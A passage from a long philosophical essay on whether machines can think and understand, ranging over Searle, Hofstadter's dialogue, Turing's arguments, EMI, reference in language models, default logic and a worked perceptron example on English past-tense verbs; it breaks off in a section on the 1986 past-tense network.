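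Searle supported his general claim with the example of the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching one shape with another and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a program, which also handles symbols only by their form, cannot by itself produce understanding. Critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

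Hofstadter's students argue about Dennett's example of a simulated hurricane. Chris points out that the simulation leaves the machine room dry. Sandy replies that a sufficiently detailed program could include simulated people, who would find the storm thoroughly wet. Outsiders would need "computational glasses" to see the damage, by looking for broken links and altered values in the computer's memory. Chris objects that anything could count as a hurricane if one were free to choose the glasses. Sandy then compares the simulation to Morse code, where a radio ham hears only buzzes but still talks about the person at the other end. Pat answers that there really is a person at the other end, perhaps in Fiji, whereas the simulated storm is like a shadow that no object casts.

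Pat wins this exchange, and Sandy admits that it is "pretty silly" to say that a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. A hurricane consists of moving air and water, so a process without them is not a hurricane and will not water anyone's garden. Sandy's comparison with calculation is much stronger, because a computer that reproduces the steps of a sum produces a real sum. A calculation consists in getting from some numbers to the right result by suitable steps, and gears, transistors or a clerk with a pencil can do it equally well. A shopkeeper can therefore give change using the total from a simulated cash register.

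Searle's examples of mental states fall on both sides of this distinction. Thirst involves a body short of water, so a program that only represents the shortage leaves out part of the thirst. But he also mentions trying to solve maths puzzles and recalling the French word for "butterfly". A program that solves a puzzle has produced an actual solution, and one that prints "papillon" has supplied the right word.

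Searle would say it has done so without understanding. On his account, a pocket calculator that prints 9 for 3 times 3 "has no idea that '3' means 3", and the meaning comes entirely from the people who use it. Pat says much the same about the cash register. If thinking must include understanding, a correct answer does not prove that a machine has thought, just as getting the right change does not prove that the cash register knows about money.

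Sandy's comparison shows that a simulation can sometimes be the real thing, but it does not establish that thought is like calculation. To support that claim, Sandy argues that billions of physically different brains all think, so thought must depend on the pattern and not the medium. But those brains differ only in detail. They are all made of the same types of living cell, so comparing them cannot show whether thought requires those cells.

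Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, takes Sandy's side about conversation. He agrees that a weather model produces no rain, but says a computer multiplying two numbers "actually calculates" and a chess program really makes moves. He thinks a conversation with a language model is equally real. Suppose a researcher proposes a hypothesis, the model raises an objection, the researcher challenges the objection, and the model restates its argument in response. Each contribution has changed what comes next, whereas a book cannot respond to a reader who disagrees with it. Denis does not infer that the model understands or is conscious. He also accepts that its promises and apologies may have no commitment or remorse behind them. His argument works for conversation because he defines it by what passes between the participants. Someone who thinks both participants must mean what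 they say will reject that definition.

### Material and history

The simulation argument and the argument from origin set different requirements, though they seem to support each other. Searle held that brains cause minds, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He remarked in The New York Review of Books that such a system "might use a different chemistry". He also allowed that a computer's electrical properties might happen to reproduce some of the brain's powers, though its program alone could not. On this view, whether a machine can think depends on what it is made of and what that material can do now, regardless of how the machine came to exist.

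Swampman shows how Searle's and Davidson's views differ. His brain is physically the same as Davidson's, so it has the same causal powers, and by Searle's standard he should be thirsty if he leaves the swamp dehydrated. He should also have beliefs, since Davidson reports that Searle thought meanings were in the head. Davidson says Swampman has no thoughts. The two would probably also disagree about a digital computer that had spent years dealing with houses and people. Searle says that no computer can think merely by running a program, but Davidson's requirement of a causal history doesn't rule this computer out. A sceptic may demand both the right material and the right history, but needs a separate argument for each.

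Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, make a demand of the first type. They imagine that there is only enough power for either an AI that begs people not to switch it off or the incubator of a premature baby, who can't say anything. They would unplug the AI, because they regard it as "at best a functional mimic". In their view, a conscious subject must be a living body that keeps itself going by its own metabolism, and experience is the process of living through this. A computer that talks about its feelings does not go through that process.

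Although Bekkers and Ciaunica speak of biology and of undergoing life, it seems Swampman could meet their requirement. He breathes and digests from his first minute, so he maintains himself as any other man does. Their case against machines also depends on a contested theory, which they call Biological Idealism, that experience is fundamental and living bodies are its outward appearance. They acknowledge that empirical data alone can't decide between this theory and its rivals, but prefer it as simpler and more coherent. A reader who doesn't share that judgement has no new experimental reason to agree with them about the AI.

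### Chopin without a life

The claim that some abilities require a human history is easier to test. Although Hofstadter sympathizes with Sandy, he used to believe a version of this claim. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he wrote that a program able to compose as Chopin or Bach did would have to wander through the world on its own and feel its way through life. He scorned the idea of a twenty-dollar "music box" that would produce new pieces in their styles on command.

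In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across a book by David Cope, a composer at the University of California at Santa Cruz, that contained a mazurka in the style of Chopin by Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence). In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, Hofstadter says he knew all of Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas very well and was sure nobody could fool him. He played the new piece several times at the piano and noticed a few small glitches, but it seemed nostalgic, a little Polish and not at all plagiarised. He might not have accepted it as a lost work of Chopin's, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. He was "truly shaken" that it had come from a program that had "never lived a moment of life".

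Cope had begun the program in 1981 while putting off other work. The Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* quotes him as saying that he wanted something to provoke him into composing by producing music in his style that he could object to. EMI analyses the pieces in its database and composes new ones in the same style without exactly copying any of them. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter reduces the method to two steps, "chop up" and "reassemble". The program reassembles fragments of a composer's work under two main constraints. Each voice must flow from one fragment to the next much as it does in the originals, and each fragment must have a similar position in the new piece to the one it had in the original. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture.

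He then played audiences short pieces by Bach and by EMI, and usually about a third of the listeners mixed them up. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the teachers of composition and music theory took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. This shows that experts can sometimes mistake EMI's music for a human composer's, but these were lecture demonstrations with a handful of pieces, so they don't measure how often that happens.

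Hofstadter feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind itself, might be much shallower than he had thought. He was troubled that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce what he had always taken for messages from one soul to another. He had long believed that people might be machines, and that idea did not trouble him.

A less gloomy explanation is that every fragment of the mazurka's style came from Chopin, who had lived, even though EMI had not. The program relied on choices he had already made about which notes follow which, so it could produce expressive music without having anything to express. EMI therefore refutes the claim that each composer of a moving piece must have lived, but not the claim that somebody had to live in order to create the style. The second claim was probably part of what Hofstadter had in mind in 1979.

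Swampman also counts against the strict version of the claim. If his hands and brain match Davidson's, he can play the piano as well as Davidson could, without ever having practiced. People learn to play by practicing, but their playing depends on the resulting state of their hands and brain, which something other than practice could in principle produce.

Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, argue more cautiously that a robot's history matters. They compare an empathetic robot to a theme-park castle, which may seem more authentic if craftsmen built its towers by the old methods. They suggest that people may likewise find a robot's empathy more authentic if the robot developed it through something like a childhood, with praise, scolding and comfort from caregivers. They also ask how a machine could understand a feeling it has never had.

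But they observe that robots, unlike people, can start from a saved copy of what another has learned. Such a robot has the results of a childhood without having gone through it. It's debatable whether its sympathy would be less authentic, but it could comfort someone as skilfully as the original robot. The cognitive scientist Robert French has argued that a thorough Turing test would still identify a machine that had not lived a human life. His argument concerns how many of the results of a human life such a machine would lack in practice.

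### What a language model inherits

A language model draws on human writing roughly as EMI drew on Chopin's music, although, unlike EMI, it does not store the works and rearrange pieces of them. The people who wrote the texts it learned from had seen rain, buried their parents and paid their taxes. Does the model inherit enough of their history for its words to be about rain and taxes?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them, which works well enough for small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help,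 because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

The story is less persuasive as a prediction of what such systems can do. Today's models have learned from far more text than two islanders could send, and they can give sensible advice about bears. But useful advice might still come from a system whose word "bear" is not about bears, so the question of reference remains.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen took the other side in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), drawing on the same philosophical tradition as Putnam and Davidson. They pointed out that a model's input is text with a history. Most people who can talk about molybdenum have never knowingly handled any. Their word refers to the metal because they learned it through a chain of speakers going back to people who had dealt with it. If reference can pass along such a chain, it may pass to a language model too. By contrast,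 when Putnam's ant happens to trace a line in the sand that resembles Winston Churchill, the line is not a picture of Churchill because Churchill had nothing to do with it.

On this view, language models have a history that sceptics thought machines lacked. A model's word "molybdenum" is connected to the metal through millions of human sentences, whereas any connection between Swampman's word and the metal is coincidental. Millikan allows for such second-hand contact in humans, saying that people may develop their concepts by interacting with things or with other people whom those things have affected.

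The chain may not be enough, though. The word "molybdenum" in a printed encyclopaedia refers to the metal, but nobody thinks the paper is referring to anything. A model's sentences might likewise get their meaning from human writers. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) found that new names are hard to explain this way. Suppose a model finds an unfamiliar pattern in a user's data, invents a name for it and keeps using the name correctly. The name did not come from any human writer, so the model cannot have inherited what it refers to. They suggested that such cases would be easier to explain if the model had something like beliefs and intentions, but they did not claim to have proved that it does.

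In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argued that a system's internal states are about the world if they stand in the right causal and historical relations to it, a view close to Millikan's account of function. They argued that further training on people's judgements can supply these relations, because people judge replies partly by whether they are true of the world. Training then preserves internal states because they track the facts. On this account, the system needs neither a camera nor a body.

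The argument is plausible for a model that raters rewarded for correctly saying where molybdenum comes from. It is weaker if they rewarded replies for sounding right, because the resulting states might function only to please the raters. Even if a model's words refer to real things, that would not settle Searle's question about thirst. Human writing can connect a model's word "thirst" with the real condition, and the model may describe dry mouths and angiotensin accurately, but this does not give it a body that needs water.

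## The argument that rule-following parts can make a flexible mind

Both sides agree that a computer carries out its instructions, but defenders of thinking machines deny that this makes the whole machine rigid. Turing argued their case mainly by finding faults in his opponents' reasoning. Hofstadter and Dennett later tried to explain how inflexible parts could form a flexible whole.

### The faulty traffic lights

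Turing accepted much of what Dreyfus would say two decades later. A driver who sees red and green together may decide that it is safest to stop, but stopping may well cause some further difficulty. Turing thought it impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, "even those arising from traffic lights". He disagreed with the sceptics only about what follows from this. Their argument, as he reconstructed it, goes roughly like this:

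1. If people ran their lives by a complete set of rules of conduct, they would be mere machines.
2. There are no such rules.
3. Therefore people cannot be machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If Rex were a cat, he would be a mammal, but we can't infer from his not being a cat that he is not a mammal, because he may be a dog. Likewise, a person without a complete set of precepts may still be a machine of some other kind. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, the traditional name for a syllogism whose shared term fails to connect the other two. (Logicians would now be more likely to call an argument of this shape "denying the antecedent".)

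The sceptic could repair the argument by assuming that every machine has a complete set of rules of conduct. Turing suspected that people find this obvious because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. He agreed that every machine has complete laws of behaviour, and he was willing to call anything with such laws a machine of some sort. So if people had no complete laws of behaviour, they would not be machines. But it is much harder to show that people lack complete laws of behaviour than that they lack complete rules of conduct. People are conscious of their rules of conduct, and one broken traffic light is enough to expose a gap in them. Laws of behaviour can be found only by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough."

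Turing gave the example of a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The program completely determined every reply, so an observer who failed to find a law would have been wrong to conclude that there was none.

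This refutes one argument against thinking machines, but it does not show that a computer could do what a driver does. Turing's broad sense of "machine" seems to include a falling stone, and a person might be a machine that no computer can imitate. Turing partly addressed this problem with the mathematical result that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any discrete-state machine, which jumps between clearly separate states, as a light switch does. The nervous system is not such a machine, because a small difference in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what happens next.

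Turing thought that a judge in the imitation game could not exploit this difference. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact value for pi. But it could choose at random among the values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 slightly more than half the time, and the judge would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Conversation is harder to imitate this way, since nobody can write down a short list of suitable replies with a probability for each.

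### Generalising from the wrong machines

Turing noticed that people who say no machine will ever be kind or fall in love usually offer no support for the claim. He thought they were unconsciously generalising from experience. A person in 1950 had seen thousands of machines that were ugly, built for a very limited purpose and useless for even a slightly different one, and naturally concluded that all machines must be like this. Turing compared such people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the machines' limitations came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare.

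*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, compares Turing's list with what computers had done by the early 2000s. In 19 of 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl examined, simple statistical methods were better than trained experts at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would succeed or a criminal would reoffend. A program that graded essays for a business-school admission test agreed with human graders 97 per cent of the time, about as often as two human graders agreed. Russell and Norvig conclude that one's first guess about the mental processes a task requires is often wrong, but they do not infer that the programs had insight. They also counted open-ended conversation among the tasks at which computers did not yet excel, an assessment that language models have since made out of date.

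Turing's explanation of why people hold these beliefs does not prove them false. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, none of them kind, has some evidence that machines cannot be kind, though it is weak evidence about machines of a very different design. The explanation also suits some items on the list better than others. More storage allows more varied behaviour, but it is not obvious how it would help a machine enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought that engineers might be able to make a machine enjoy them, but that it would be idiotic to try. He thought the inability mattered only because it makes it harder for people and machines to be friends in the way people are with each other.

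Turing had a second explanation for such items. He wrote that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things would not make much of an impression, because the sceptic thinks that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". The objection then becomes that the machine would do the thing without feeling anything. Marvin Minsky gives a later example in Edge's *Falling in Love*, where an imaginary Citizen grants that machines can add up columns of numbers and assemble cars, but insists that nothing mechanical "could ever have genuine feelings like love". The Citizen could watch a machine behave lovingly for years and still say that its feelings were not genuine. Turing was right to treat this as a disguised argument about consciousness, but identifying it as one does not answer it, and he replied to Jefferson's version separately.

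### How a machine's rules can change

Turing argued that a machine can learn while its rules of operation stay fixed. Those rules are supposed to describe how the machine will react whatever happens to it, which may seem to leave nothing for learning to change. But learning changes other rules, "of a rather less pretentious kind", which are valid only for a time. Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws by a procedure that the Constitution lays down and that ordinary laws can't alter. (Americans can amend the Constitution, so the comparison is not perfect.) In a language model, the fixed procedure by which the training program adjusts the weights corresponds to the Constitution, and the weights correspond to the ordinary laws. The document that Anthropic calls a constitution belongs with the ordinary laws in this comparison,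 because it helps to determine the weights.

Turing sketched one machine of this kind. It stores propositions and classes some of them as well established. Suppose its teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine records as a well-established fact that the teacher said so. It also has as a well-established fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the command "Do your homework now", which becomes well established as well. The machine is built to carry out any well-established command automatically, so it starts the homework.

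Only this last link is an instruction of the kind a traffic-light controller follows. "Do your homework now" is a precept that the machine got from its teacher. But Turing added that the machine might produce other precepts itself by generalising from experience, such as a rule against using a method once another has proved quicker. If such a machine is possible, a machine can acquire rules that nobody gave it. Those rules would still have exceptions, and Turing did not say how well the machine would deal with them.

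### Educating a child machine

Turing proposed that machines learn, partly because writing the whole program by hand would take so much work. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish a program that could play the imitation game well, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". An adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program.

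Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the machine corresponds to what an animal inherits, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would improve it.

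In *Child machines*, Proudfoot describes Turing's attempt to teach a child machine. It started with an incomplete program, in which a "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. The only programmable computers Turing had in the 1940s were "paper machines", people who followed a set of rules using paper, pencil and rubber. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and Turing called the result "disappointing". He also saw that rewards and punishments convey very little information. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he could recite it. The teacher would therefore also need "unemotional" ways of communicating, such as orders in a symbolic language.

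Others had more success on a small scale. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger ran a program on a computer at Cambridge that simulated a small child on shopping trips. Proudfoot reports that it learned which items each shop stocked and could go directly to the right shop when it later needed one of them. This modest example illustrates how a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still come to do something they don't specify. Oettinger's program set out how to store what the machine found, and the machine's earlier searches determined which shop it went to next time.

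Turing expected that the teacher of a more advanced machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The machine would be like a pupil who had learned much from his master but had added much more by his own work. Proudfoot explains that Turing compared the programmer to a schoolteacher, who does not claim credit when a child learns to make discoveries independently.

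### Rigid parts and a fluid whole

Hofstadter took up the same problem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it odd that researchers wrote long lists of strict rules to make inflexible machines flexible. His solution was rules on many levels: ordinary rules, metarules for changing them, metametarules for changing the metarules, and so on. For example, a machine that has bought Jack a second kite might have a metarule for narrowing any rule about presents that disappoints a child. If the narrowed rules kept failing too, a rule on the next level could replace the metarule.

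Dreyfus would probably ask what determines when the machine applies its metarules. Hofstadter answers that the levels of rules do not go on for ever. In passages of the book that Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes* collects, he agrees that people change their own mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules. But these are "software rules", and "the rules at bottom do not change". People can choose to think about a different subject, but they can't change how their neurons work by thinking. Similarly, a computer program can seem to rewrite itself while an unchanging program beneath it, called an interpreter, treats it as data. The lowest level is hardware that obeys the laws of physics, so it needs no further rule to make it operate.

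This answers Carroll's Tortoise, but it does not fully answer the complaint about exceptions, since metarules may have exceptions too. Hofstadter makes it plausible that a machine with many levels of rules would handle exceptions better than a machine with one, but only a working machine could show whether it would handle them as well as a person.

Hofstadter used the same reasoning against Arthur Samuel, who had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he did. Samuel argued that no computer ever wants anything, because somebody else programmed it. On this view, a machine would have desires of its own only if it had programmed itself from nothing, which is absurd. Hofstadter replied, in another of the passages that Rutgers collects, that no human being is a "self-programmed object" either, yet people have desires. This is a good reply, because Samuel's argument would rule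 out human desires too. Hofstadter added that machines may someday have wills "by reason of organization and structure", as people do. This is a conjecture, and the reply to Samuel supports it only by removing an objection.

Hofstadter's main example of rigid parts producing flexibility is the living cell. In his dialogue, Sandy says that DNA and enzymes "really are mechanical and rigid and reliable". Pat, who studies biology, agrees but says that when these parts work together, "all that mechanicalness adds up to something very fluid".

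The gut bacterium *E. coli* shows how simple parts can together respond flexibly. Without lactose, a protein sits on the bacterium's DNA and blocks the genes for digesting it. When lactose arrives, the cell turns some of it into a substance that binds to the protein and changes its shape, which makes the protein come off the DNA. The cell then makes the enzymes that digest lactose. But if glucose, a better food, is also present, other molecules keep production low. The bacterium thus behaves as if it were following a rule with a sensible exception, although no molecule in it represents the rule or the exception.

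Sandy's description of the cell is slightly oversimplified, though. Molecules move randomly, and genetically identical bacteria in the same surroundings can behave differently. A sceptic could say that the cell is fluid because its parts are less rigid than Sandy thinks. A computer is a clearer example. As Hofstadter has Sandy point out, a weather program can run flawlessly on correct data and still make a wrong forecast, because it has only limited data about something very complex. Turing had made the same point by distinguishing "errors of functioning", in which a machine departs from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which it produces a false statement. A machine can make many errors of the second kind without making any of the first. If following instructions perfectly doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, there is no reason to assume that following them rigidly must make a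 machine rigid in conversation.

Sandy also adapts an argument from Dennett's book *Brainstorms*. If a cash register can't really calculate because it can only spin its gears, then it can't really spin its gears either, because it can only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people can't calculate, since they only fire their neurons. The argument shows that "it is only following rules" can't by itself be an objection to thinking machines, because people can be described in a similar way at a lower level. A sceptic has to say what else is wrong with the machine. Searle did so when he said that brains have causal powers which a program lacks, and Dennett's argument does not address that claim.

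One way to describe the higher level is to take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics or from how the thing is designed to work. Both are far too slow for someone playing against a good chess program, who will do better to assume that it wants to protect its king and has noticed the threat to its rook. Dennett told of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was accurate and useful, although no line of the program contained such a rule. Bringing the queen out early was a law of behaviour that arose from instructions about other things.

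The usefulness of the intentional stance does not show how much of a mind a thing has. In a postscript to the dialogue, Hofstadter cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that even makers of electric blankets explain their products with phrases such as "it thinks it is too hot". Hofstadter accepts that people sometimes extend mental terms validly and sometimes misuse them. Sandy thinks the interesting moment will come when a program takes the intentional stance toward itself and tries to work out why it acted as it did.

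Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he described two analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". One compares a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Most minds, he thought, respond to an idea with less than one idea on average, but a few produce a whole theory, and perhaps a machine could do so too. The other analogy compares the mind to an onion. We explain some mental operation mechanically and strip it off as a skin, expecting to find the real mind underneath, but we find another skin. Perhaps the last skin has nothing in it. Turing was right not to rest much on the onion analogy, because a reader persuaded by it would be generalising from the operations that people have explained so far to all the rest. He had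 criticised his opponents for generalising in much the same way about machines.

### Does emotion come with thought?

In the Hofstadter dialogue, Sandy makes a bolder claim, that emotions are "an automatic by-product of the ability to think". Hofstadter had similarly predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that programmers would never put emotions into a machine directly, for example by writing a "falling-in-love" subroutine, because its emotions would arise from its organisation. Chris sees no obstacle to building a machine that makes complex decisions but feels nothing. Sandy would test such a machine by asking it about music and novels, and Chris worries that it would fail and nobody would recognise its intelligence.

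Sandy first challenges Chris to say where emotional questions end and unemotional ones begin. A machine would have to know a lot about human motives to explain a great novel or advise someone on a complicated romance. But knowing about an emotion is different from having it. A doctor who has never had a migraine can understand migraines well enough to treat them.

Sandy then argues that any intelligence must have motivations, because it has to attend to some things and ignore others. Sandy would not be talking to Chris without an interest in the subject, and this interest is made up of countless small biases and priorities. Sandy says that a million of these together amount to desires. But a chess program also weighs some things more than others, and Sandy is quite certain that it feels no disappointment when it loses. So, on Sandy's own account, priorities are not enough. Sandy thinks a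 conscious machine would also need a flexible model of itself, but Chris could ask again why a machine with such a model must feel anything.

Sandy's remaining argument is that enough "feelingless calculations" in a huge, coordinated organisation will have properties on another level. The cell shows that flexibility can arise this way, and in that case we can explain how. Once we know what the protein on the DNA does, we can see why the bacterium makes the enzymes only when there is lactose to digest. Sandy says, "It just all adds up!" but offers no comparable explanation of why calculations organised in a certain way would feel like something.

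Chris's view later gained some support from computer chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, so it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter (2001) looked back on his predictions under the heading "How Young I Was, and How Naive". Deep Blue's win shows how easily even a careful thinker can overestimate what else comes with an ability, but it does not refute Sandy, who already thought a machine could play good chess without being conscious.

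The training that Turing proposed for his child machine leaves the same question open. He defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal as one that makes them more likely to recur. He pointed out that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". A machine taught this way might learn when to comfort a weeping colleague and when to look away, but we could not tell from its success whether the punishments had hurt.

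## How machines learn exceptions

It is hard to test whether a machine has learned when to comfort a weeping colleague and when to look away, because people often disagree about which is kind. The past tense of English verbs is easier to test, because speakers agree on nearly all the answers. Most verbs add "-ed", as "walk" does, but the past tense of "go" is "went", and a child who says "goed" has learned the rule without the exception. The sceptics are right that some machines can learn such an exception only if somebody gives them another rule, but other machines can learn it without one.

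### A list and a default

The simplest program for the past tense has one rule and a list of exceptions. If a verb is on the list, the program prints the form next to it. Otherwise it adds "-ed". It will print "goed" until a programmer adds the entry "go: went", and it will still print "undergoed" afterwards because "undergo" needs its own entry. The sceptics are right about this machine, if an entry counts as a very narrow rule.

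In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter published *default logic*, a more flexible way to state rules with exceptions. Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Suppose a machine using ordinary logic has stored "all verbs add -ed" and "go is a verb". If someone then adds "go does not add -ed", the machine still concludes that "go" adds -ed, and now holds a contradiction. A programmer could change the rule to "all verbs except go, see, take and so on", but then the machine would have to prove that "walk" was not one of the exceptions before it could produce "walked".

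Reiter wrote a default as a prerequisite, a colon and a justification, with the conclusion below a line. Written on one line, a default for verbs is:

verb(x) : ¬abnormal(x) / adds-ed(x)

The sign ¬ means "not". The machine may conclude that x adds "-ed" if x is a verb and nothing it has stored contradicts the assumption that x is not abnormal. It doesn't have to prove that "walk" is normal. If somebody adds the statement abnormal(go), the machine can no longer use the default for "go", and it withdraws the conclusion that "go" adds "-ed". (It needs a further statement to produce "went".)

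Strictly speaking, this machine learns an exception without gaining a rule, because the default has not changed and abnormal(go) is a fact about one verb. A sceptic could fairly reply that this makes little difference, because somebody still has to supply the fact. Jack's second kite raises the same difficulty as before. "Nobody wants two of the same present" works well as a default, but the machine will be wrong about dollar bills until it learns, or infers from something else, that they are abnormal presents.

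Defaults can also conflict. Logicians usually illustrate this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans by default are not, Reiter's logic allows two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't, and provides no way to choose between them. "Comfort people who are crying" and "leave people alone if they want privacy" may conflict in the same way in the corridor. A programmer can give one default priority over the other, but McDowell would say that a kind person sees which matters more in this case, and that no fixed ranking would always match her judgment.

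In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense on a very large scale. Its staff entered by hand, in a formal language, things that everyone knows and nobody bothers to say. Most of the statements held only by default. The staff also sorted them into contexts, so that vampires could exist in a novel without existing in biology. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough to learn the rest by reading. When he died in 2023, it contained many millions of statements and had some commercial uses, but it had not become a general learner. Cyc is the most determined test so far of Dreyfus's forecast that facts and rules would lead to a dead end, and the result supports him, though Cyc did not test machines that learn in other ways.

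### The same verbs in a network

A very small neural network can learn from corrections alone not to add -ed to "go". It represents each verb by three numbers, called features. The first is 1 for every verb, the second is 1 only for "go", and the third is 1 only for "walk". "Go" is therefore (1, 1, 0) and "walk" is (1, 0, 1). The network also has three weights, which start at (2, 0, 0). To score a verb, it multiplies each feature by the corresponding weight and adds the results. A positive score means "add -ed" and a negative score means "don't". A score of zero is undecided, and the training program treats it as a mistake.

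After a mistake, the training program adjusts the weights by the verb's own features. It subtracts them if the score should have been lower and adds them if it should have been higher. Training on the two verbs in turn goes like this:

| Verb | Score | Result | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 2 | wrong: subtract (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| walk | 1 | right | (1, −1, 0) |
| go | 0 | undecided: subtract (1, 1, 0) | (0, −2, 0) |
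| walk | 0 | undecided: add (1, 0, 1) | (1, −2, 1) |
| go | −1 | right | (1, −2, 1) |
| walk | 2 | right | (1, −2, 1) |

Two corrections on "go" and one on "walk" are enough. A verb that was not in the training data has the features (1, 0, 0) and scores 1, so the network treats it as regular.

The network received the correct answer for "go" but no rule about it, and the training program followed the same instruction for both verbs. Yet the second weight, −2, now acts much like an entry in a list of exceptions, because it affects only "go". A sceptic might say that training simply added such an entry, which is a reasonable description of this example because "go" has its own feature.

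Networks differ more from lists when verbs share features. Suppose the second feature is 1 for every verb that rhymes with "sing", and the network is trained on "sing" instead of "go". The arithmetic is the same, so the weights again end at (1, −2, 1). The verb "ring", which was not in the training examples, also has the features (1, 1, 0). It scores −1, so the network correctly does not add "-ed", even though it has no rule for this exception and no entry for "ring".

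Unfortunately "ping" rhymes with "sing" too, and its past tense is "pinged". This is an exception to an exception, like the weeping colleague who hopes that somebody will ask what is wrong. If the third feature is 1 only for "ping", so that "ping" is (1, 1, 1), a few more corrections lead to the weights (1, −2, 2). "Sing" then scores −1, "ping" scores 1 and an unfamiliar verb that doesn't rhyme with them also scores 1, which are all correct. (The network decides only whether to add "-ed". It would need more outputs to produce "sang".)

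A network this simple can't learn some patterns of exceptions. For example, a staircase light often has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let b be the weight that always counts, and let u and v be the weights for the two switches. The light should be on when either switch alone is up, so b + u and b + v must both be positive, and so must their sum, 2b + u + v. The light should be off when both switches are down or both are up, so b and b + u + v must both be negative. But their sum is also 2b + u + v, which can't be both positive and negative. So there are no suitable weights for training to find.

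The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was already training networks by correction in the 1950s, and he called them perceptrons. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights had limits of this kind, and most researchers gave up on neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complained in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that the book gave the impression of having settled the question for networks with more layers too, although its proofs did not apply to them. A second layer solves the staircase problem. One unit can detect whether at least one switch is up and another whether both are, and the output can count the first unit for turning on the light and the second against it.

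### The past-tense debate

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to produce the past tense of English verbs. Its weights connected sound patterns in a verb with sound patterns in its past tense. It had no list of irregular verbs and no rule about "-ed". Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a mechanism could behave as if it followed rules without representing any rule explicitly. They also reported that the network made mistakes in roughly the same order as children, many of whom say "went" at first, then "goed", and then "went" again.

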